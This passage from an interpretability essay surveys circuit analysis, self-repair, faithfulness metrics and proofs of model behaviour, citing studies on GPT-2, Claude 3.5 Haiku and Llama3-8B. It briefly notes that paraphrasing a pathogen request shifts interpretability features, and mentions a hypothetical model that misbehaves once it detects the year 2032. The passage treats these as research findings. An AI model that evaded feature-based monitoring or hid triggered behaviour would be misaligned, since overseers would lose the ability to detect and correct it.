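The year circuit performs best. Even in its ten worst cases with unrestricted pairs, its top answer matched the model's. Most of these cases had a start year such as 1694, which leaves few possible later years in the century. The activations outside the circuit came from sentences with a start year ending in 01, which allows nearly every later year in the century.

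uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that sentences about a kiss or a necklace did especially badly in the name task, and they suggest that components outside the circuit may respond to romantic contexts. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With unrestricted pairs, six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six used the same sentence, and the other four cases involved a basketball. The dataset also contained only eight objects.

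Sampling can provide a limited guarantee. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This doesn't limit how bad the worst 1% of inputs can be. It also applies only to prompts built from the same template, so searching the original name template would never have found the errors that occur when both names are repeated.

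These results show where the circuit misdescribes the model, but the model itself may still be right, as it was in the name task's ten worst cases. A similar search could look for a faulty component by ranking prompts by how much the component favours a wrong answer over the right one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* judges circuits more formally, using statistical tests to check how well six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, how localised they are and whether they contain unnecessary parts.

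### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

The invented head is a simplified version of a mechanism that OpenAI researchers found in a real model. In most networks, nearly every neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, which makes it hard to trace a single behaviour. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

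For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits that did equally well in an ordinary model with similar overall performance. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

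The researchers reduced the circuit for closing lists to seven nodes, each a single channel or neuron, and four connections. One attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. The average serves as an estimate of nesting depth. A later head favours "]]" only if this estimate is high enough.

From this mechanism, the researchers predicted two ways to make the model fail. The misleading comment mentioned earlier contains a stray bracket that raises the average, while a very long list lowers it. When a nested list was very long, the complete model did close only one bracket. Its errors followed the weakening of the averaged signal, as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists and may use the same kind of averaging, but the researchers did not trace their mechanism.

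The researchers found another head in the next layer that computes nearly the same average. They left it out of the final circuit and strengthened the first head's signal to compensate. The second head gives the model little protection, because both heads average over the text and a long list should weaken both signals together.

The account is also incomplete. The researchers examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and they acknowledge that the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Even replacing the irrelevant parts with activations from random text was a much harder test than replacing them with averages. The account still correctly predicted a new failure.

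### Misleading a model about the length of a line

Gurnee and colleagues' study shows how a similar approach can work in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break a line in the right place, the model has to estimate how many characters the line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

Several attention heads share the job of counting the characters since the last line break. Each of those in the first layer makes a rough estimate by counting about four characters for each token and adjusting for tokens longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads together predict the count fairly well (R² = 0.93), and 11 heads from the first two layers predict it better (R² = 0.97).

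Other heads estimate how much room is left, and each is most informative over a different range. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but summing the outputs of three such heads separates these cases. The heads compensate for one another's weaknesses, just as rules that fail on different inputs do.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a weakness by examining what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. Records of code changes use "@@" to mark positions, so starting the count there can make sense in those records, but not in ordinary prose.

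The researchers then inserted "@@" into a piece of prose without changing the length of the line. Before the insertion, the model had correctly predicted a line break with a probability of 0.79. Afterward, the heads divided their attention between the symbols and the previous line break, which disrupted the prediction. As a control, the researchers tried 180 different two-character insertions in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the model's top prediction. A few, including ">>", "}}" and other sequences associated with code, were much more disruptive. The more an insertion changed the heads' attention, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction.

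The "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. This makes it less likely that the insertion affected only the choice of where to break a line.

The researchers found this failure by studying the heads in text outside the original task. A test set of ordinary prose would not have revealed it. The same strategy may work for many other heads. Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles, any of which might interfere with the role under study.

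### Removing unwanted features

A faulty component with several roles is also harder to repair, because ablating the whole head removes the useful roles along with the harmful one. Targeting individual features is more precise. Researchers often find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

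In 2024, researchers used these features to build circuits and to remove a shortcut from a classifier. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They listed the features that influenced the classifier's decisions, had a person judge which ones concerned gender, and ablated those. The classifier then relied less on gender and did better on biographies of male nurses and female professors.

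This approach works without a balanced dataset, which is useful when researchers can't collect examples that break the pattern. However, a person has to recognise the unwanted features. Gender features are relatively easy to recognise, but a feature that represents the share of opening brackets could easily be mistaken for one that tracks nesting. The circuits can also be very large. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, explaining a behaviour this way takes thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

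Later work has used features in larger models, though often to explain behaviour rather than repair it. The line-break study drew on a list of 10 million features. The OpenAI researchers instead trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learned to translate activations between them. They changed one channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark at the start of a string, then translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers gained some control over the ordinary model this way, but they did not remove a faulty rule from it.

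One of the developers of causal scrubbing has since argued that researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks instead of by how faithful their explanations are. The classifier experiment comes close to meeting that standard. But better performance after removing features doesn't show that the researchers found every component that used the shortcut, or that the removed features had no other purpose.

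### What the search costs

Finding a faulty rule this way takes a lot of human work. The OpenAI researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, even though they had designed the models to be easy to understand. Such models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so developers are unlikely to build their most capable systems this way. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say their detailed analysis took a lot of researcher time, and they were studying the length of a line, which is easy to measure. Most of what a language model does involves concepts that are much harder to measure.

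The procedure also depends on a good guess about the shortcut. If nobody suspects that length matters, the researcher has no reason to add long lists to the test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out the same limitation in methods that test a proposed causal structure, since testing the wrong proposals can leave the real structure undiscovered. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the counting mechanism by probing and patching but made little progress, partly because they had not realised that the model represents the line's width separately from the number of characters so far. Automatically discovered features gave them better guesses. Worst-case search can also find failures that nobody predicted, but only among the inputs it samples.

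Scoring components by their direct contributions misses those that act only through other components. Ablating each component on each family of inputs can capture these indirect effects, but it can also make the wrong component look faulty. A component that supplies correct information looks harmful if a later one misuses that information. Some of the word-matching heads in BERT could look faulty for this reason.

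A search that ranked heads by their direct contribution to predicting a line break would probably have missed the heads that respond to "@@". These heads supply an estimate of the number of characters, which the model turns into that prediction only after several more steps.

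## Could the explanation be at fault and not the network?

Judging components one at a time can make a sound computation look faulty. Suppose two heads together add 2 to the logit of the right token on every input. On half of the inputs, the first head adds 4 and the second subtracts 2, and on the other half they swap roles. The network is never wrong, yet each head lowers the right token's logit on half of the inputs. Weight decay would slightly favour two heads that add 1 each, but the model's answers would be the same.

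A sceptic can argue that many apparently faulty rules are errors in the explanation. Researchers may have divided the network in the wrong places, given its parts labels that don't fit, or used tests that changed what they were measuring.

### Neurons that serve several features

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Four neurons form six different pairs, so six features can each activate a different pair. If n_i is the activation of neuron i, a later component can detect the feature assigned to neurons i and j by computing

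max(0, n_i + n_j − 1).

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together represent nested lists. When nested lists are the only feature present, both neurons have an activation of 1 and the other two neurons have 0. The formula then gives 1 for nested lists and 0 for the other five features, so the later component makes no mistake.

Neuron 1 looks much worse on its own because it also belongs to two other pairs. It fires for every nested list, but if the six features are equally common and occur one at a time, nested lists make up only a third of the inputs that activate it. A researcher could easily mistake it for a crude detector of nesting.

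Superposition can also cause real errors. If a nested list occurs with the feature assigned to neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons have an activation of 1, and the formula detects all six features although only two are present. The arrangement is reliable only if features rarely occur together.

This objection has less force against the bracket study, because Rai and colleagues measured what each component adds to the logits, not what activates it. A neuron that raises the logit for ")))" along with the one for "))))" affects the output, whatever other purposes it serves. That effect is harmless only if other components outweigh it.

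### Labels that don't fit

A neuron can also differ from its label because the label is wrong. Nikankin and colleagues matched an arithmetic neuron to a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. For example, a hypothetical neuron might respond to every answer from 140 to 169 and no others, with each answer equally common. If the candidate rules include the range from 150 to 179, that rule covers 20 of the neuron's 30 answers, or 67%, which is enough for a match. The neuron then seems to miss the answers from 170 to 179 and to respond wrongly to those from 140 to 149, although it detects the range from 140 to 169 perfectly.

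Poor labels may therefore explain some cases in which arithmetic neurons failed to respond to problems that their rules covered, but not why Llama3-8B gets some additions wrong, because the labels don't affect the model's answers.

### When other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a player is known for. For most layers and prompts, ablation had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution suggested. The effect should normally be at least as large, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later components.

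Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. It also made some late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the score of the model's top answer, lower it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for backup heads that Wang and colleagues had suggested it was.

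In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this compensation, called self-repair, when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit.

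One cause is a later neuron that partly cancels a head's output. If the head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Scored alone, the neuron would look faulty because it lowers that logit, but it may just be keeping the total at a suitable level.

Another cause is the rescaling before the final scores. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, which reduces the divisor and magnifies every remaining contribution. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, and the head contributed d to a logit z, the new logit is

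z′ = (S / S′) · (z − d).

With z = 10, d = 0.5 and S / S′ = 1.06, the new logit is about 10.07, slightly higher than before, so the head looks harmful although it was helping. A rival token with a logit of 8, to which the head added nothing, rises to 8.48, so the right token's lead falls from 2 to 1.59. A researcher who measured this lead instead of the single logit would have seen that the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda saw logits rise in this way when they set the output of a head in Pythia-160M to zero. They roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers.

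The word "repair" may be misleading, since it suggests a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation comes from a counterweight that is always present, which different kinds of ablation release to different degrees. A result from Pythia-410M in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly fits this account. As the researchers removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the suppression of copied tokens gradually fell almost to zero. But other heads also contributed more, and cutting only the direct connections to these backup heads did not produce the same response.

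Cancellation also occurs when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly reverse the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The effect was absent before training, and changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. The researchers suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones.

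On this reading, a component that supports a wrong answer may only supply a candidate for the next layer to check. This could apply to the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3, one of the five families. It is a weaker explanation for the name circuit or the bracket errors in GPT-2 XL, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding the components that self-repair hides by removing the main components first, then measuring how much more important each remaining one becomes. On the name task, this recovered the known backup heads, which can otherwise look the same as irrelevant ones. But compensation is usually incomplete, so components that look faulty alone may not always add up to a correct computation.

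### What a faithfulness score depends on

Circuits face a similar problem, because their faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that define such a test:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, connections or complete paths;
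- what to replace their activations with;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

If researchers replace activations outside the name circuit with averages over similar sentences, the averages still carry whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit only has to choose the right name. If the researchers use zeros instead, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name is needed. The circuit has a different task in each test, so a low score on one and a high score on the other need not conflict.

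Restoring a signal can also be a more lenient test than destroying one. If the experimenter runs the model on a sentence with three unrelated names and copies in the circuit's activations from the original sentence, the restored information can travel through connections outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit on the original sentence blocks those connections. Miller and colleagues conclude that published scores depend partly on the methods researchers chose. A component's place in a circuit, and therefore its supposed role, can depend on those methods too.

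### Different circuits for the same task

A search may find several circuits that pass the same test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits of this kind in GPT-2. They gave each of about 32,500 connections an on–off switch and trained the switches so that few connections stayed on, those connections could do the task, and the rest of the model could not. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

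For the name task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name 100% of the time with every other connection set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. This overlap is very small, though greater than the 46 or so connections that two random selections of the same sizes would share. On eight other tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

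The researchers also ran the search 20 times for each task. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of the 20 circuits for the name task, only 11 appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starts, the circuits shared 20 connections out of 6,560.

These figures exaggerate the difference between the circuits in one respect. The circuits shared a much larger proportion of their heads and MLP blocks than of their connections, so they often joined the same components in different ways. They also only had to prefer one name to the other. With another search method, the least similar pair of name circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the search rewarded only the right name, but 34% when the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

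The search results also depended on the kind of ablation. A third method found name circuits averaging 353 connections when it replaced activations with ones from other prompts, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that some very different selections of components must have almost the same effect on the answers, because there are so many possible selections. They count 156 components in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, which allows fewer than 10^47 selections. But if a circuit's output could take ten distinguishable values on each of 50 prompts, there would be 10^50 possible results, more than the number of selections, and the argument would no longer guarantee a match. The proof also treats the components' effects as approximately additive and leaves out rescaling. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

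They argue that the alternative circuits are all active in the normal model, unlike dormant backups. The evidence for this is less convincing, because training thousands of switches may produce a circuit that does the task with parts the complete model uses differently.

The smallest circuit they found may be an example. It has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. On its own, the circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers, which usually lower the score of the right name in the full model.

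The circuit gives L10H7 no information about where to attend, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, it will lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. The head would then favour the right name in the small circuit and the wrong one in the full model. An apparent fault in the head can therefore depend on how the rest of the network directs its attention.

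Even these three connections were not clearly essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because removing one link should already break the chain. When the researchers excluded all three connections from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good circuits when they separated the prompts by the order of the names. So whether the connections seemed essential depended on what the researchers counted as one task.

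These results weaken the claim that a particular component implements a behaviour. A successful circuit shows one way the component can help produce the behaviour, but other circuits may use it differently or not at all. The bracket study raises a similar doubt, because strengthening either of two separate sets of heads corrected the same errors. Measurements of the complete model are less vulnerable to this objection; for example, if a head added 3 to the logit of a wrong token in a normal run, finding another circuit doesn't change that.

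### Dividing the network differently

If heads and neurons are the wrong units, better ones might show that what looks like a mixture of rough rules is a few sound mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for such units in the weights. Its method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern and adds one vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. A piece can span several heads, so if the outputs of two heads in the same layer always sum to 2, one piece could cover both by always adding 2.

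The method trains the pieces so that each input needs as few as possible. The unneeded ones must also be removable in any combination without changing the output, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Otherwise, two pieces that cancel each other could seem unneeded, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. Removing only one changes it, so the method counts both as necessary.

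The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Among the pieces that helped it close an angle bracket, some still followed general rules and others specific ones, so better units did not reduce the behaviour to a single rule on that prompt. But the general pieces may be working correctly as part of a division of labour, so this is better evidence that the pieces follow different rules than that any of the rules are faulty.

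Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a cheaper method that does not train a separate network. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two matrices:

W ≈ A · B

Most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. The researchers replaced one matrix at a time in models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. Their circuits preserved the same share of task performance with fewer connections than circuits from competing methods.

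The researchers also compared their units with two other ways of factoring the same GPT-2 matrix, which reproduce it exactly but lack the zeros. Both needed more connections to reach the same task performance. How complicated a circuit looks therefore depends partly on how researchers divide the network.

Smaller circuits can still contain mixed rules. Yan and colleagues examined six highly ranked units for the task of completing a range of years. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to syntax or named entities. Those two could be irrelevant or could carry useful information about the sentence. The researchers also found that units interact when they feed into the same MLP neurons, and they caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

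These results don't settle whether mixtures of faulty rules shrink when the units improve. A direct test would repeat the bracket experiment with the new units to check whether more of them favour the right token on several sub-tasks. Some faults might remain, because the weight-sparse model has simpler circuits than ordinary models but still miscounts brackets in long lists.

### Does the fault predict the model's errors?

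The best way to decide between the two readings is to use the supposed fault to predict where the whole model will fail. If the component's rule is really faulty and affects the answer, the model should make more errors on new inputs where the rule fails than on similar inputs where it works. If the component only looks faulty because researchers studied it apart from the rest of the network, the model should make about as many errors on both kinds of input.

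The explanation of the weight-sparse model passed this test, because researchers had predicted the model's errors on long lists from how it estimates nesting depth. The line-break study provides similar evidence, since inserting "@@" disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's prediction more than most control insertions did. The controls matter because almost any strange insertion might cause some errors.

Nikankin and colleagues could not attribute Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors to a lack of matching neurons. In Othello-GPT, the neuron that assumes a capture follows a faulty rule, but later layers correct its error, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model lacks information about who owns the discs.

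Researchers who only count errors can miss a faulty rule that other components narrowly outweigh, so they should also measure the right answer's lead over its rivals. Suppose the lead is 3 on ordinary prompts and 0.5 on prompts where the rule should fail. If ablating the component restores the lead to 3 on those prompts, its rule was probably harmful even though the model never made an error. If the lead was no smaller on those prompts to begin with, the rest of the network may fully correct the rule, or the researchers may have described it wrongly.

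The bracket study doesn't include this test, because Rai and colleagues scored the components and measured the model's errors on the same template. A good first test would use lines with some brackets already closed. If a head ignores the closed ones, it should push the model towards closing too many, and weakening that head should make this error less common.

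## Can an explanation made of many rules guarantee anything?

If an explanation correctly predicts a model's errors, that is good evidence for it, but any test covers only the inputs researchers try. A guarantee has to cover every input in a stated range. How hard it is to give one depends largely on how many separate rules the explanation contains and how much they affect one another.

The correctness of column addition is easy to guarantee. Each column adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases. A method that gets the resulting digit and the new carry right in all 200 will correctly add whole numbers of any length.

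The invented set of 47 rules for answers up to 999 takes more work to verify because each rule needs its own check. A correct rule for answers that end in 8 is no evidence that the rule for answers from 150 to 179 is correct. If all 47 respond to exactly the right problems, the fact that only one number satisfies every rule that applies completes the proof. But if some rules have exceptions, the answer depends on which ones fail together, so a researcher has to examine combinations of rules. With k rules, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs and 2^k combinations of any size.

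| Rules | Pairs | Sets of three | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 47 | 1,081 | 16,215 | about 1.4 × 10^14 |
| 3,200 | 5,118,400 | about 5.5 billion | about 10^963 |

The last row uses the number of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues examined for each arithmetic operation. Many combinations never occur, since no answer ends in both 7 and 8, but ruling them out also requires an argument.

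If components only add to the logits, checking them one at a time does guarantee something:

smallest total ≥ sum of each component's smallest contribution

However, the guarantee is often useless. In the example of the two heads that swap roles, one adds 4 to the right token's logit while the other subtracts 2, so their total is always 2. But each head can contribute as little as −2 when checked separately, so the formula guarantees only a total of at least −4, even though the two heads are never at their worst on the same input. A researcher has to check the heads together to prove that the total is 2.

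### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation a guarantee takes on a task small enough to check every input. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists.

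The explanation has two rules. The head attends more to larger numbers, and it copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by one makes the head give it about 3.4 times as much attention. In a typical model, the copying rule is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this rarely matters because only about one list in 7,000 contains nothing higher than 6.

To turn the explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. They proved that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A bound of 70% means the model is right on at least 70% of lists, and possibly many more. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case. The researchers measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

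| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2^47 (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use the rule about larger numbers | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the model more cheaply | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 28.3% |

The second proof works because attention produces a weighted average. For the list 50, 12, 31, 8, the proof only has to check lists containing the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. If the model is right on all of those, it must be right on the original. This saves far more computation on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, running the model on every list would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the number used to train GPT-3. The shorter proof took less than two minutes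 and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

The third proof is about 16 times shorter than the second, but its bound is 25 points lower. Both proofs are about the same models, so the lost points come from gaps in the explanation and the pessimistic assumptions the proof uses to fill them. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found the same trade-off between length and tightness. Among short proofs of similar length, the bound was usually tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

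One improvement to the third proof shows how much interactions matter. Two parts of the calculation can depend on the same number in the list. Bounding them separately allows a different value of that number in each part, which is the same error as assuming both heads are at their worst together. The researchers reduced this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before bounding them. Without that step, the bound was only 34.9%.

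### How small errors add up

The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the model the researchers studied most closely, they removed the main patterns from these matrices. What remained could change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, which is small compared with the change of about 7 in a number's score when the number goes up by one.

But finding 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices in full, which a short proof is meant to avoid. When the researchers bounded each matrix separately by the most it could stretch any vector, the limit rose to 43. With a measure of each matrix's size that takes less computation, it rose to 2,732. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so an error of 2,732 could reverse the order of any two numbers, and the proof would guarantee nothing.

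A more careful method reduced the limit to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices. A gap remains because nobody has a short explanation of why the errors mostly don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no such explanation exists, in which case understanding each component better would not be enough to prove that the whole model is reliable.

### Hundreds of neurons that follow one rule

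A network can have many components without having many rules. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add numbers modulo 59 using the Pizza method, the alternative to the Clock. For each frequency k, the method gives a possible answer c the score

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP block and what comes out, but they confirmed the description by running the block on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that each of its 512 neurons contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the neurons for one frequency approximate the integral

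∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. One rectangle is a poor estimate of the whole area, so a neuron could look like a crude rule on its own. But a single formula describes all the rectangles, and the error depends on their widths and positions. The researchers could therefore calculate a useful limit on the error directly from the weights, in time proportional to the number of weights. They did not have to check the neurons in pairs.

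The Pizza method is also known to be weak when k(a − b) is close to π. The first factor is then close to zero, so that frequency barely distinguishes the right answer from the others. The models compensate with secondary frequencies, each twice one of the main ones. An explanation that left these out would describe the main rule correctly but make the model look less reliable than it is.

A failed proof can also show that an explanation doesn't apply to a particular network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that learn group operations, a broad class that includes modular addition and carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another. Earlier studies had claimed to explain such networks but had missed much of their structure. The paper's new explanation led to useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of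 the networks where the proofs failed turned out not to follow the explanation.

### Attempts on language models

Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for networks with one simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce them automatically for language models. It uses a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations in several layers with a single list of features. The proof estimates each layer's output from these features and tracks how far the estimate could be from the real activations:

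ε_l ≤ K · ε_(l−1) + e_l

Here ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify earlier error, and e_l is the new error the layer introduces. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, ε_l exceeds 10 after ten layers.

Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the features' total influence on a neuron. The researchers then trained the crosscoder to concentrate this influence in fewer features. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron and token preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with all its features, compared with 10% before.

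This would make a proof much shorter, because it could often leave out combinations of features. But concentrating the influence further made the crosscoder a worse description of the model. The method gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer, but its bounds for the whole model still guarantee nothing.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) set a narrower goal in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested whether the features researchers read from a model stay the same when someone rewords the input. In one example, paraphrasing a request about cultivating a pathogen changed the dominant features to ones about workplace culture. They then used formal verification software to prove limits on how far the features' description of a layer can differ from the layer's real activations, for all inputs in a small region around a sentence.

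Retraining the features for one layer of GPT-2 reduced the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. The model itself may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. The proofs cover single layers in models with up to about 2 billion weights, and the software cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a complete model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for circuits with provable guarantees, has the same limitation.

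### Estimating without a proof

A proof must cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a model has 100 unexplained errors, each equally likely to add 1 to a logit or subtract 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, but if the errors are independent, their total will typically be about 10. Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of this kind might solve the problem of accumulating errors.

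The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing such estimates, which it calls heuristic arguments. Here "heuristic" means a principled estimate without a proof, not a rule inside a network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher explains that the estimates must never assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour.

His example is the share of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, ordinary sampling estimates 52%. A heuristic argument could instead presume that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. It would count the 1,000 results but still expect half of the remaining numbers to have an even number of prime factors, so its estimate would stay almost exactly at 50%. If the presumption is wrong, so is the estimate, and the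 method needs a further argument to correct it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this approach to networks with random weights. Their method starts with the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. It can also track how neurons vary together in pairs, threes or larger groups. In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of compute. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

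The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would usually have contained no such events. Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures matter because they can become much more common when a model's circumstances change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

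### What an estimate would need for a network of mixed rules

Random networks are unusually easy to estimate because their neurons depend on one another only weakly. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million sets of three, but in a wide random network the estimate can leave out the larger groups with little loss of accuracy. Training removes this advantage by adjusting components to work together. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network, which worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the weights were no longer random.

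Estimating how often a network that mixes rules fails would require identifying which rules fail together. Suppose a model makes a mistake only if two heads are both wrong, and each is wrong on one input in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the model fails on one input in a million. If both heads are wrong on the same inputs, it fails on one in 1,000, and an estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of 1,000. Shared errors also limit majority voting, and the two averaging heads in the weight-sparse model probably share errors on long lists.

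An estimate of a model's error rate can also be too high. In Othello-GPT, later layers correct the neuron that wrongly indicates a capture, so an estimate that treated the neuron's errors and their corrections as unrelated would predict too many illegal moves. A useful estimate would need to include the dependencies that matter without examining every combination of rules.

The Alignment Research Center proposes monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it appears, because it may be hidden in the finished weights. This could suit networks whose later rules build on earlier ones, such as the model that kept its first-line rule after learning to trace variables. The estimate would also need a description of the inputs the model will receive, since a shortcut's error rate depends on how often exceptions to it occur.

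It isn't clear that anyone could find a good enough explanation for a model that has learned a vast number of separate facts and rules. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* offers a reason for optimism, which is that training already finds workable compromises between memorising separate facts, such as "apples fall down" and "pears fall down", and replacing them with a general theory. A search for explanations might do the same if it had a suitable way to score them. However, ARC's researcher acknowledges that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify a model's structure and use it in an estimate.

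## What does this mean for explaining advanced AI systems?

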